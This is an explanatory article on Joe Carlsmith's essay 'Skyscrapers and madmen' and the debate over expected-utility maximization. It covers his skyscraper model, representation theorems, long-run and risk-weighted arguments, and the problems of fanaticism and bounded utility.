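# Joe Carlsmith's "Skyscrapers and madmen": why trust expected-utility reasoning?

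## The essay and its picture of expected utility

"Skyscrapers and madmen" is an essay in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published it on 16 March 2022 on his blog, Hands and Cities, as part 1 of his series *On expected utility*. He also posted it to the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay examines expected-utility maximization (EUM), a rule that many economists and philosophers treat as the standard of rational choice under uncertainty. Someone following it weights the value of each possible result of an action by its probability, adds these up, and takes the action with the highest total. Carlsmith broadly favours the rule, but he wants a reason to follow it when a decision comes only once and will probably achieve nothing.

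Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, according to *Joe Carlsmith*, his profile on the website of the research group Forethought. He wrote the series while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, though he did most of the writing on his website outside that job, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). At Anthropic he became, with Amanda Askell, a lead author of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's account of the values it intends for its AI model Claude.

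The essay is the first of four, which Carlsmith gathered within days into a single document, *On expected utility* (2022). He says he would have loved to read something like the series when he first met the subject. In part 1 he pictures EUM as a city, argues against defending it by appeal to long-run results, urges readers to examine how the theorems that support it work, and replies to the objection that anything can count as a maximizer. Part 2, of 18 March, gives three arguments for preferring a long shot at saving many lives to a certainty of saving one. Part 3, of 21 March, works through three proofs that derive EUM from conditions on preference, taking the probabilities for granted. Part 4 covers arguments for the probabilities themselves. In 2024 the online textbook utilitarianism.net published Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's *Expected Utility Maximization*, a guest essay that Vikram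 Balasubramanian adapted from parts 1 and 2.

### Options A and B

Carlsmith breaks EUM into three steps. The maximizer first assigns a probability to each possible outcome of each action. They then assign each outcome a utility, a real number for how good it is or how strongly they prefer it. Finally they choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For an action with n possible outcomes, whose probabilities p add up to 1 and whose utilities are u,

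EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

One example runs through the whole series. Option A saves one life for certain. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody. Carlsmith supposes that every life counts equally, so that saving a thousand is a thousand times better than saving one. If saving nobody has utility 0 and saving one life has utility 1, then

EU(A) = 1 × 1 = 1

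EU(B) = 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10

and the maximizer takes B. The margin is wide: B would still come out ahead with a 0.2% chance of success, and would only draw level with A at 0.1%.

Carlsmith and Balasubramanian use the same numbers in a choice between two charities. One pays for intensive treatment that is sure to save a single patient. The other spends the same money giving an older drug to 1,000 people. There is a 1% chance that the drug works against a new strain of the disease, and if it does, it works for all of them. They also distinguish the expected number of lives saved from the number we should expect to be saved, which are often confused. The second charity saves ten lives in expectation, but it will actually save either a thousand or none, and none is far more likely.

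### The skyscraper model

Carlsmith represents each action as a city to make the expected-utility sum visible. The ground is a square with an area of 1 that represents everything that might happen. Each outcome gets a plot whose area equals its probability, and a building covers the plot, with a height equal to the outcome's utility. Each building's volume is therefore probability times utility, and the buildings' total volume is the action's expected utility. An expected-utility maximizer picks the city with the greatest volume.

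City A is one building of height 1 that covers the entire square, so its volume is 1. City B has a single tower of height 1,000 on one hundredth of the square and nothing on the rest, so its volume is 10. Carlsmith admits that his drawing does not capture the difference in height, and few drawings could, because if A's building were three metres high, B's tower would reach three kilometres. For simpler cases he uses two dimensions, with probability on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis, so that expected utility is an area.

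Because the ground has an area of 1, a city's volume equals its average height. If B's tower were knocked down and its material spread evenly over the whole square, it would lie ten deep, against A's one. The average doesn't show how the material was originally distributed, so a certainty of saving ten lives, an even chance of saving twenty, and B's one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand all come to 10. Anyone who objects to EUM as such is likely to object here, because they are troubled by the bare ground, which volume ignores.

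The units on the vertical axis are partly arbitrary. A maximizer can multiply every utility by the same positive number c, and add the same number d to each, without changing any choice. Carlsmith explains in part 2 that c stretches every building in the city by the same factor and d lifts the whole city into the air. Stretching multiplies the volume of every city by c, so the bigger city stays bigger. If heights are still measured from the old ground level, lifting adds a layer of depth d across the entire square. Every city has a square of the same size, so every city gains the same volume, d. With c = 2 and d = 3, the expected utility of A goes from 1 to 5 and that of B from 10 to 23 (0.01 × 2,003 + 0.99 × 3), so B's is still higher.

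These changes preserve the ratios between gaps in utility, and a maximizer's choices depend on nothing else about the scale. Carlsmith gives the example of a gardener who wants to go for a walk on an afternoon when deer may come and eat the garden. Suppose that saving the garden is worth ten walks. If "walk and garden" is 1 and "walk and no garden" is 0, then staying at home with the garden safe is 0.9. If p is the probability of deer, walking has an expected utility of 1 − p, so the gardener should walk only if p is below 10%. The threshold is still 10% if the same three outcomes are set at 100, 0 and 90, or at 150, 50 and 140. Stretching only the tallest buildings would change the ratios, and so could change a maximizer's choices.

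### How much better is saving a thousand?

The height of B's tower depends on a premise about value that is not part of EUM. Carlsmith stipulates that utility rises in proportion to the number of lives saved, though a weaker premise would be enough to favor B. If saving nobody has utility 0 and saving one life has utility 1, B beats A whenever saving a thousand lives has a utility above 100. But EUM alone doesn't put it above 100. Someone who puts it at 50 gets 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 for B, chooses A, and still maximizes expected utility. So does someone whose utility grows with the square root of the number of lives saved, for whom saving a thousand lives has a utility of about 32 and B has an expected utility of about 0.32.

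Carlsmith accordingly writes in his summary that EUM leads to a focus on unlikely, high-stakes events "in combination with plausible ethical views". Carlsmith and Balasubramanian grant in a note that claims about adding up lives go beyond the formal structure of a value-neutral decision theory, but in their main text they use the city to argue for the proportional view. They suspect that many people would call city A bigger than city B because clouds hide the top of B's tower. Psychologists have long observed that people are bad at comparing large numbers of sufferers, and on this account people often prefer A because they fail to take in how much a thousand lives amount to.

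That diagnosis may well fit many people who choose A, but it cannot fit all of them. Some might see B's tower clearly and judge it shorter than Carlsmith does, which is consistent with EUM because they simply value the thousand lives less. Others might accept the tower's full height and still object to the bare ground around it, where B saves no one. If they refuse B for that reason, they are rejecting EUM itself, and they are the people Carlsmith owes an argument.

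### Representation theorems

The argument Carlsmith likes best rests on mathematical results called representation theorems. Each starts with a person's preferences, without assuming any utilities. It shows that if those preferences meet certain conditions, there is a way to assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The person chooses as if they were calculating expected utilities, but they don't need to calculate anything.

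The best-known example comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Option B is a lottery, and so is option A, with one outcome at a probability of 100%. In part 3 Carlsmith sets out the four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
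- **Transitivity:** if the person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer X to Z.
- **Independence:** a preference for X over Y survives mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- **Continuity:** if the person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

Preferences between lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function that gives one lottery a higher utility than another exactly when the person prefers it, and that makes every lottery's utility equal to its expected utility. The function is unique except for the changes of scale described above, so the preferences determine the proportions of the city but not the height of a storey.

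The utilities come from preferences. In Carlsmith's toy case, someone ranks a world of puppies above a world of frogs, frogs above flowers, and flowers above mud. Puppies, the best outcome, get utility 1, and mud, the worst, gets 0. To find the utility of frogs or flowers, we find the chance of puppies that would make a gamble between puppies and mud as good, to this person, as getting that outcome for certain. If that chance is 80% for frogs and 10% for flowers, their utilities are 0.8 and 0.1. We can then value a lottery with a 30% chance of frogs and a 70% chance of flowers by replacing each prize with the gamble the person likes equally well. The overall chance of puppies is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, so the lottery's utility is 0.31, which is also its expected utility.

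Applying the same method to options A and B shows that the theorem settles little by itself. If utilities come from choices between gambles, then holding that a thousand lives have a thousand times the utility of one means being indifferent between saving one life for certain and a 0.1% chance of saving a thousand. Anyone with that attitude already prefers B, so a person who balks at B does not assign those utilities. Carlsmith accepts this. He writes in part 2 that EUM constrains how choices fit together but gives no guidance about what is "worth it". A representation theorem can give a reluctant person a reason to choose B only through other preferences they already hold about less daunting gambles.

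Those preferences have to outweigh a strong reason against choosing B. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, B saves nobody, and the person whom A would have saved dies. Carlsmith calls this "predictably losing", which means choosing an option that will probably leave you in a state you like less than one you could have had. Over thousands of such choices, with independent odds each time, B would save far more lives than A, but a person may face such a choice only once. Why choose B then, when it will probably save no one?

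## Can the long run justify a single gamble?

The most familiar defence of B is that, over a long series of such choices, always choosing B would save roughly ten times as many people as always choosing A. Carlsmith calls this the "quick argument" for EUM.

The series doesn't have to be enormous. In any run of fewer than 1,000 rounds, a single success puts B ahead, because that success saves more people than A does in all the rounds combined. The probability of at least one success in n rounds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50% at 69 rounds, 63% at 100 and 99% at 459. Someone who had to make this choice every day for a year and a half could comfortably choose B.

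Carlsmith thinks the argument is sound but too limited, partly because it needs the failures to be independent. Suppose B saves the thousand people only if seven particular digits far along in pi are all odd. The chance is about 1 in 2⁷, or 0.8%, so B still has a much higher expected utility. But the digits are the same in every round. If any of them is even, B fails every time, and someone who never learns the results can keep choosing it forever without saving anyone.

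The other difficulty is that some choices come only once. Carlsmith imagines a person who will only ever do one thing, which is choose between A and B. Defenders of EUM still recommend B to this person, but they can't justify this by appealing to the long run. Choosing a career is similar. Carlsmith thinks it can be worth spending a whole working life on preventing some existential catastrophe, even if the risk is low and the work will probably be irrelevant. But nobody can change careers hundreds of times, and a person may never find out whether their work mattered.

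### When repetition misleads

Repetition can also work against the maximizer. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* describes a gambler who starts with £1, values money in proportion to its amount, and may stake everything on each of a series of fair coin tosses. Heads triples the stake and tails loses it. Staking everything raises expected wealth by half on each toss, so the maximizer always does it. After ten tosses the gambler's expected wealth is about £58, but the gambler has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having £59,049 and otherwise has nothing. If the game goes on, ruin is practically certain.

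This happens because the gains multiply. When gains add up from round to round, as lives do with A and B, the option with the highest expected amount tends to do best over a long series. But when each stake is a share of what the gambler has left, the best option in the long run tends to be the one with the highest expected logarithm of wealth. In Schwarz's game that means staking a quarter of one's money each time, which multiplies the money by 1.5 on heads and by 0.75 on tails. A hundred tosses with fifty heads then turn £1 into about £361.

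In both cases, the way the rounds combine determines the shape of the function to maximize, whereas in a representation theorem the person's own preferences between gambles determine it. So the two defences of EUM support slightly different conclusions. The long-run argument supports EUM for any utility function only if we assume that a person's total utility is the sum of the utilities from each round, which is a substantial claim about what the person cares about.

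Schwarz also proposes repairing the argument by considering a finite series of different decisions. The usual version imagines the same decision repeated forever, which never happens, and a result about the infinite limit wouldn't rule out choosing badly for the first 10¹⁰⁰ decisions. If the decisions in the finite series are independent, a strategy's average total utility is the sum of its expected utilities in each decision, and the variance of the total is the sum of their variances. Under some further conditions, the total will probably be fairly close to its average. The set of decisions must not depend on earlier choices, which excludes the ruined gambler, and no single decision may have stakes that dwarf all the others.

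A commenter on Schwarz's post correctly objected that only the average result per decision settles down, while people care about the total. The typical gap between a total and its expected value grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the better strategy's expected advantage grows faster. After 100 rounds, B's expected lead over A is 900 lives, with a standard deviation of about 995. After 10,000 rounds, the expected lead is 90,000, with a standard deviation of about 9,950. The repair therefore answers the complaint that decisions never repeat exactly. It doesn't help with the digits of pi, and it explicitly excludes a choice whose stakes are far larger than those of the person's other choices.

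### A community of choosers

If one life is too short for the long-run argument, perhaps the choice could repeat across people instead of across time, with everyone who shares your values following EUM. Carlsmith gives four reasons why this isn't enough. First, defenders of EUM want B to be the right choice even if nobody else ever faces one like it. Second, some people have aims that nobody else shares, so they can't appeal to a common effort. Bob, for example, wants Bob to eat as many corn fritters as possible. Third, other people may not act as you do, and then it is unclear why you should choose as if they did. Fourth, failures can be correlated across people as well. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth, and every maximizer joins the effort to stop it, there is a 95% chance that all of them are wasting their time.

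In 1878, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a community as the answer to a similar puzzle. A man must draw one card from either a pack of 25 red cards and one black or a pack of 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black one everlasting misery. Obviously he should draw from the first pack, but Peirce found it hard to say why, because he took a probability to be the proportion of successes in a long series of similar cases, and this man will draw only once. If he drew the black card from the first pack, his only consolation would be that he had chosen reasonably, which would be of no use to him.

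Peirce saw that a longer life would not remove the problem, because a person makes only a finite number of choices and all of them may turn out badly. He concluded that a person can reason about chances only by caring about what happens to an unlimited community. He gave the example of a soldier who rushes to scale a wall, knowing that he will probably be shot but that the regiment will take the fort if all of its soldiers rush forward.

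Hilary Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, thinks Peirce found a deep problem but gave an answer Putnam can't believe. If he risked everlasting misery, Putnam would pick the pack with the better odds to save himself, not to support a rule that benefits humanity. Yet he can't give any further reason for going by the odds in a case that will never recur. He holds that we have a basic obligation to be reasonable, which doesn't derive from the long run and has no further justification.

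Putnam's reply to Peirce is convincing, but it supports B less than it might seem to. Both of Peirce's packs offer the same two outcomes, and the better pack will probably deliver the good one. One can therefore insist on the better odds without any view on how to weigh a small chance of a large good against a certain small one. Between A and B, going by what will probably happen favours A. But Peirce's puzzle is also a problem for someone who refuses B because it has a 99% chance of failing. That person too is letting a probability guide a single choice, and if probabilities mattered only over a long series, the refusal would have no basis either.

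### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which refusing B can be fully rational, even for someone who thinks that saving a thousand lives is a thousand times better than saving one. Johanna Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, and Hayden Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, both set it out. Buchak adds a third ingredient to probabilities and utilities, a risk function r, which expresses how much weight a person gives to a chance of doing better. To find the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of an option, list its outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ. Start from the worst, and add each further step up in utility, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that far:

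REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where P₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the second worst, and so on. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has a function that gives less weight than that to chances short of certainty, and Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p². Option A still scores 1. Option B scores 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, so this person chooses A.

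Squaring the probabilities amounts to running a gamble twice, independently, and valuing it at the worse of the two results, on average. B would have to succeed both times, which has a one in ten thousand chance. In Carlsmith's city, the tower keeps its full height of 1,000, but its plot shrinks from a hundredth of the ground to a ten-thousandth. A square-root utility function instead shortens the tower and leaves the plot unchanged. Buchak's theory therefore suits someone who sees exactly how much good B could do but still minds that it will probably do none. However, the theory gives up Independence, one of the conditions behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

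The theory also accounts for many people's willingness to accept a long series of bets that they would refuse singly. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague turned it down, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximizer must refuse the series if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during it. An REU maximizer can still accept the series. With r(p) = p² and money valued in proportion to its amount, one bet scores −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, while Thoma finds that a series of three or more has a positive score.

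### Safe choices in a long life

Thoma then argues that this success undermines the theory. People face long series of small risks, even if nobody offers them as a bundle. She assumes that a rational person is "resolute", meaning they pick the best overall plan at the outset and carry it out. She also assumes that they should try to choose as they would if they had all their life's decisions in view. Such a person accepts Samuelson's bet each time, as a maximizer of expected money would. Someone who considers each bet on its own refuses all hundred and forgoes an almost certain gain, with an expected value of $5,000. Thoma concludes that for small stakes REU theory offers no real alternative to EUM. If its defenders drop either assumption, almost any pattern of choices fits the same risk function, and the theory gives people little guidance.

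With r(p) = p², an REU maximizer first prefers always choosing B to always choosing A at 12 rounds, when the policies score about 12.9 and 12. A more cautious person, who cubes the probabilities, switches at 43. But at 12 rounds the B policy still has an 89% chance of saving nobody, and it becomes more likely than not to come out ahead only at 69 rounds. So an REU maximizer may agree with EUM long before repetition stops B from being a probable loser. If someone found B hard to accept because it would probably lose, the agreement between the two theories is not much comfort.

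Michael Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, extends the long-run argument to moral choices in general. In his main example, an official chooses between a treatment with a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 50% chance of saving none, and another that is sure to save 400. Many people would choose the sure treatment. But if a hundred officials faced independent choices like this, always choosing the risky treatment would very probably save more people than always choosing the sure one. Zhao puts the chance that it would save fewer at 2.8%, which appears to include ties, where exactly 40 of the risky treatments succeed. Without ties, the chance is about 1.8%.

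In a long series of independent choices, even if the choices differ, the expected advantage of the riskier options grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the spread of results grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. Zhao argues that everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse would therefore prefer a policy of always taking the option with the higher expected value.

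Zhao gives two arguments for moving from the policy to the single choice. The first is that a person should be resolute across their own life. The second is a form of rule consequentialism, on which each of us should follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. Carlsmith calls this kind of community argument slippery. If I ask why I should follow the rule when other people won't, Zhao answers that I would be exempting myself without grounds, and so failing to treat others as my equals. That may be a good reason of fairness to choose B, but it doesn't show that B is the better bet, and it doesn't resolve the case of Bob and his fritters.

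Zhao concedes much of what Carlsmith needs for his objections. Zhao's argument requires independent risks. It does not apply to someone near the end of life, who has too few decisions left, unless they are bound by a plan they made when young. It also does not apply when one decision has higher stakes than all the others combined. Zhao regards these as exceptions to a rule that holds for almost everyone almost all the time, but they are the main cases for Carlsmith, who wants to know whether to stake a career on EUM.

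Wilkinson shows that the long-run argument has further exceptions, though he also proves a result that supports it. For a wide range of risk attitudes, and any two options with different expected values, the cautious theories agree with the risk-neutral one after enough repetitions. The same holds for a choice that comes only once, if enough other risky choices follow it. But the number required may be more than anyone could face in a lifetime. His example compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. The gamble's expected value is only 1% higher, and someone whose utility grows with the square root of the number cured should keep to the safe option for up to 2,540 repetitions. With Carlsmith's numbers, where B's expected value is ten times A's, the same person would switch at 11.

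Some disagreements persist however often the choice recurs. A cautious person will always prefer one certain cure to an even chance of two, because the expected values are equal. People with certain utility functions, such as exponential ones, keep the same attitude to a gamble whatever they have already won or lost, so repetition never changes their minds. And for any number of later gambles, there is some earlier choice with stakes so high that a moderately cautious person would still play safe. Wilkinson's examples of such choices include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons, Katharine McCormick's decision to fund research on the contraceptive pill, and the choice of a first career.

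Wilkinson's defence of caution is strongest for these rare decisions. For everyday ones, he says the theories can still recommend playing safe if people have more extreme risk attitudes. He thinks these attitudes are not so extreme once we remember how many choices lie ahead. This is harder to accept, because a resolute person who sticks to A through 1,000 rounds must prefer saving 1,000 lives to a policy with a 99.95% chance of saving more. Few people who balk at a single gamble on B would defend that preference. But Carlsmith's objection still holds for one-off choices with high stakes, where Wilkinson agrees with him that the long run doesn't settle the matter.

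### Choosing for people elsewhere

*Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson 2022) offers another way to treat a single choice as part of a long series. It starts from evidential decision theory, on which you should judge an option by the probabilities you would have on learning that you had chosen it. Other people reason much as you do, so if you choose B, you learn that many others in similar situations probably choose their own version of B. What happens to the people they affect matters morally as much as what happens to those near you. So a single moral choice is in effect a choice between A many times over and B many times over.

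With a finite number of similar choosers, the exceptions from Wilkinson's other paper remain. But several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many such choosers. Wilkinson compares infinite worlds by adding up the value within a region and letting the region grow. A world where all the choosers take the option with the higher expected value is then better, with probability 1, than one where they all take the alternative, so no degree of caution can justify the alternative. He argues that even a modest probability of an infinite universe is enough to favor the option with the higher expected value, unless a person has very strange attitudes to risk.

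This argument goes further than the others towards meeting Carlsmith's objections. It applies to a choice you make only once, and to a career. It assumes only that the people whose choices resemble yours outnumber those who tend to do the opposite, not that everyone cooperates. It also covers the asteroid case, because the outcomes need not be independent as long as the correlation between them fades with distance, and an asteroid heading for Earth is little evidence about asteroids in other galaxies. The whole effort on Earth then counts as one trial among many, most of them on planets that people on Earth will never see.

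However, the argument depends on evidential decision theory, which is controversial, and Wilkinson allows that a reader who finds risk neutrality absurd may take his result as an argument against that theory. He also limits the conclusion to moral choices, so it doesn't apply to Bob. Nor does it help with gambles on the digits of pi, which are the same in every galaxy. If B fails here because a certain digit is even, it fails for everyone whose gamble depends on that digit. And if a universe contains only one chooser, who makes only one choice, there are no other choices for it to be evidence about.

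## Consistency arguments and the problem of tiny probabilities

Since long-run arguments can't justify a single gamble, Carlsmith turns to the representation theorems. He complains that people who defend EUM often list the theorems' conditions, perhaps debate them, and then jump to the conclusion without giving the proof. This leaves a newcomer with "apparently the scary math says so", and Carlsmith wonders how many fans of EUM have ever worked through a proof.

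Carlsmith accepts that a proof can be valid even if its users don't understand it, but he had three reasons for wanting to understand this one. First, someone who follows the rule may predictably let people die or waste years of work, and he wanted to feel the force of the reasoning before living that way. Second, he worried about coercing himself. People may well obey a rule if they believe that some math they will never understand makes them "silly and bad" otherwise, but he doubted that this was healthy or would last. Third, people who skip a proof may not notice what it assumes, and the proof he presents has an assumption that matters a great deal when probabilities are tiny.

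### Three arguments for option B

In part 2, Carlsmith borrows steps from the proofs to argue for B directly. He begins with a gamble that few people would call a predictable loss. He would rather toss a coin that saves five people on heads and nobody on tails than save one person for certain. He would also rather toss a coin that saves fifteen people on heads than save five for certain. The two combine into a gamble that saves fifteen people if two coins both land heads and nobody otherwise. This has a 75% chance of saving nobody, but he argues that anyone who accepts the two simple gambles should prefer it to A.

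If you prefer a coin toss to save fifteen lives over saving five for certain, then by Independence you should still prefer it when both options depend on a first coin landing heads, with nobody saved on tails. So you should prefer the double toss for fifteen to the single toss for five. You already prefer the single toss for five to A, so by Transitivity you should prefer the double toss to A.

Someone who refuses this step is open to a money pump. Before the first toss they prefer the single toss for five, but if the first coin lands heads they would rather risk the five lives on a second toss for fifteen. If they start with a ticket for the double toss, they will pay a dollar to exchange it for the single toss, then another dollar to change back if the first coin lands heads. Half the time, they will have spent two dollars to return to the gamble they started with.

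To argue for B, Carlsmith supposes that saving x lives for certain is as good as an even chance of saving 2x. Saving one life for certain is then as good as a 1 in 2 chance of saving two, a 1 in 4 chance of saving four, and so on. After seven doublings, it is as good as a 0.78% chance of saving 128. B offers a 1% chance of saving even more people, so B is better than A.

Each step assumes that utility is proportional to the number of lives. Carlsmith notes that the argument still works if you require somewhat more than double at each toss, but seven tosses lead to B only if you require no more than about 2.68 times as many lives each time. Someone who requires 2.9 times as many would accept both of Carlsmith's opening gambles but would need about 1,725 lives after seven tosses, so they can consistently choose A. Carlsmith more or less concedes this when he says that, from the point of view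 of EUM, the coins are just a reminder of how much more you can value one outcome than another.

His second argument uses an urn with 100 numbered balls. B saves 1,000 people if you draw ball 1. Bob is one of them, and it makes no difference to him whether his life depends on ball 1 or ball 2, so you can move him to ball 2. You can then move Sally to ball 3, and so on, until you save ten people whichever ball you draw. That is clearly better than A, which saves one. If none of the moves made things better or worse, B is also better than A.

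But if someone dislikes B because it will probably save nobody, they won't agree that the moves are neutral. Moving Bob raises the chance of saving at least one person from 1% to 2%, which they will count as an improvement. The urn argument therefore assumes that their concern is mistaken. Carlsmith admits that lives are an easy case for EUM, because the value of saving one person plausibly doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

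In the third argument, 1,000 people are drowning. Option A saves one of them, chosen at random, so each has a 0.1% chance of surviving. Option B gives each of them a 1% chance. All of them would want you to choose B, and Carlsmith asks in what sense you would be helping people if you chose A. This is the most convincing of the three arguments, because it makes no assumption about how utility grows with the number of lives. It is weaker if you know whom A will save, since that person would want you to choose A. Carlsmith replies that knowing this shouldn't matter, because if it did, everyone in the water should pay to stop you from finding out.

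A reader who commented on *On expected utility, part 2* gave a different reason for hesitating. To the reader, the choice had felt like an emergency, where you can be confident of a nearly certain rescue but may easily be wrong about a 1% chance. When the reader imagined deciding more slowly and knowing that the probability was 1%, B seemed much more clearly right.

### From seven coin tosses to thirty

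The coin argument can continue past seven tosses. After thirty, saving one life for certain is as good as a roughly one-in-a-billion chance of saving about a billion people. With slightly more people to save, the argument implies that you should let the one person die to take a gamble that is almost certain to fail.

EUM implies fanaticism whenever utility is unbounded. Take any sure outcome, with utility v, and any probability p above zero. Because utility has no upper limit, some outcome has a utility greater than v/p, and a chance p of that outcome has a higher expected utility than v. Carlsmith calls fanaticism a red flag, but he points out that every good argument for EUM will lead to it if utility is unbounded, and thinks we should still judge those arguments on their merits.

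*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a well-known example called Pascal's Mugging. A stranger asks you for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If you think there is any fixed chance, however small, that he can deliver whatever he promises, he can keep raising the offer until paying him maximizes your expected utility. Carlsmith observes that such cases add complications that a draw from an enormous urn would not have, including an adversary and a probability that seems made up.

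Carlsmith thinks a 1% probability is large enough to act on, but he doesn't know how to tell which probabilities are too small. His best guess is that the answer involves bounded utility functions, though he hasn't worked this out and doesn't expect to like the result.

The proof Carlsmith presents in part 3 bounds utility because it assumes a finite number of possible worlds, like the four in the example of puppies and mud. There is therefore always a best world, and its utility of 1 is the maximum. The four conditions on preference don't imply a bound by themselves. Someone who ranks gambles by the expected number of lives saved, with no limit on that number, satisfies all four conditions as long as each gamble has a finite number of possible outcomes.

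This changes if a single gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. In the St Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses you save 2ⁿ lives. The expected number of lives saved is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on. Each term equals 1, so the sum is infinite. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of playing this game be worse than saving one life for certain. But any chance of playing, however small, also has infinite expected utility, so the condition fails. As Kosonen notes, standard versions of the theory require utility to be bounded.

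### What a ceiling costs

To see what a bound does, suppose that saving N lives has the utility

u(N) = N / (N + 1,000)

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. Saving one life has a utility of about 0.001. Saving 1,000 has a utility of 0.5, so B has an expected utility of 0.005 and still beats A easily. But a chance p of saving any number of people, however large, has an expected utility below p. Someone with this function will therefore never give up one certain life for a chance smaller than about 1 in 1,001.

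The coin argument now stops after nine tosses. The first seven lead to a 0.78% chance of saving about 147 lives, which is still worse than B. After nine, saving one life for certain is as good as a 1 in 512 chance of saving about 1,047. A tenth toss is impossible because saving 1,047 people has a utility above 0.5, and an even chance of saving any number of people has an expected utility below 0.5. This person would save 1,047 people for certain rather than accept an even chance of saving everyone on Earth.

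Every bounded function that keeps rising towards its ceiling has this feature, since some outcome is always more than halfway to the ceiling. Replacing the 1,000 in the formula with a million would lower the smallest acceptable chance to about one in a million, and the person would start to refuse coin tosses at about a million lives instead of a thousand. Someone still has to choose where the line falls, which is the question Carlsmith couldn't answer.

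The function also ranks saving a million people for certain above a 99.9% chance of saving a trillion, with expected utilities of 0.999001 and just under 0.999. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this kind of preference timid. They imagine that you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 probability of ten years, then that for a 0.999² probability of a hundred, and so on. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them your chance of living another day is less than one in 10²¹.

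They prove that any theory has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, which is roughly what other writers call fanatical, and recommend taking all the trades. It may be timid, and imply that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Or it may violate Transitivity. The risk-weighted theory from the long-run debate doesn't avoid the problem. Squaring probabilities gives a one-in-a-billion chance a weight of one in 10¹⁸, but if utility is unbounded, a large enough prize still makes up for that.

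Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a timid person's choices depend on people those choices can't affect. Suppose that the utility function above applies to everyone alive, including a million people in a distant galaxy. Saving one person here then adds much less utility, and so does saving a vast number, but the utility of saving one shrinks by a larger factor. The smallest chance of saving a vast number that is worth taking over saving one person for certain therefore falls from 1 in 1,001 to 1 in 1,001,001. You would have to find out how many people lived in other galaxies before deciding whether a gamble was too unlikely to succeed.

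Kosonen shows that combining bounded utility with the view that well-being simply adds up can lead us to choose options that are worse for some people and better for nobody. Carlsmith's drowning case can be adapted to show something similar. Suppose a billion people are drowning, and you can either save one of them at random or take a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving them all. The gamble makes each person 500,000 times more likely to survive. But with the function above, the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.0005, compared with about 0.001 for saving one person, so you would save the one even though all billion people would want you to gamble. Anyone who chose B because every drowning person wanted it would find this hard to accept.

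### The defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) concludes that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. In his main example, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, expected value favours the research. Wilkinson admits that this conflicts strongly with his own intuition.

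He doesn't trust that intuition, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a perfectly safe one. This gives someone who rejects B a good reason to reconsider. It is less persuasive when the probability is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because the fact that people ignore some small chances that obviously matter doesn't show that every chance matters.

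His stronger arguments don't assume EUM. Kosonen gives a closely related argument with numbers much like those of A and B. You can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 101. On a distant planet that you can't affect, rescuers have a 1% chance of saving nobody and a 0.99% chance of saving each number of people from 1 to 100. Suppose your gamble would succeed exactly when they save nobody.

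If you play safe, there is a 1% chance that the total saved on both planets is 1 and a 0.99% chance of each total from 2 to 101. If you gamble, there is a 1% chance that the total is 101 and a 0.99% chance of each total from 1 to 100. The only difference is that gambling moves a 0.01% chance from a total of 1 to a total of 101, which is better on any reasonable view of risk. If what happens on the other planet shouldn't affect your choice, the gamble must also be better on its own. The same reasoning works for any probability, however small, as long as the prize is large enough.

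The doubtful premise is that faraway events never matter. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines this argument, and Kosonen explains how the premise leads to a contradiction when gambles have infinitely many outcomes. If faraway events don't matter, playing a St Petersburg game on two planets must be better than playing an inferior version, which always saves one person fewer, on both.

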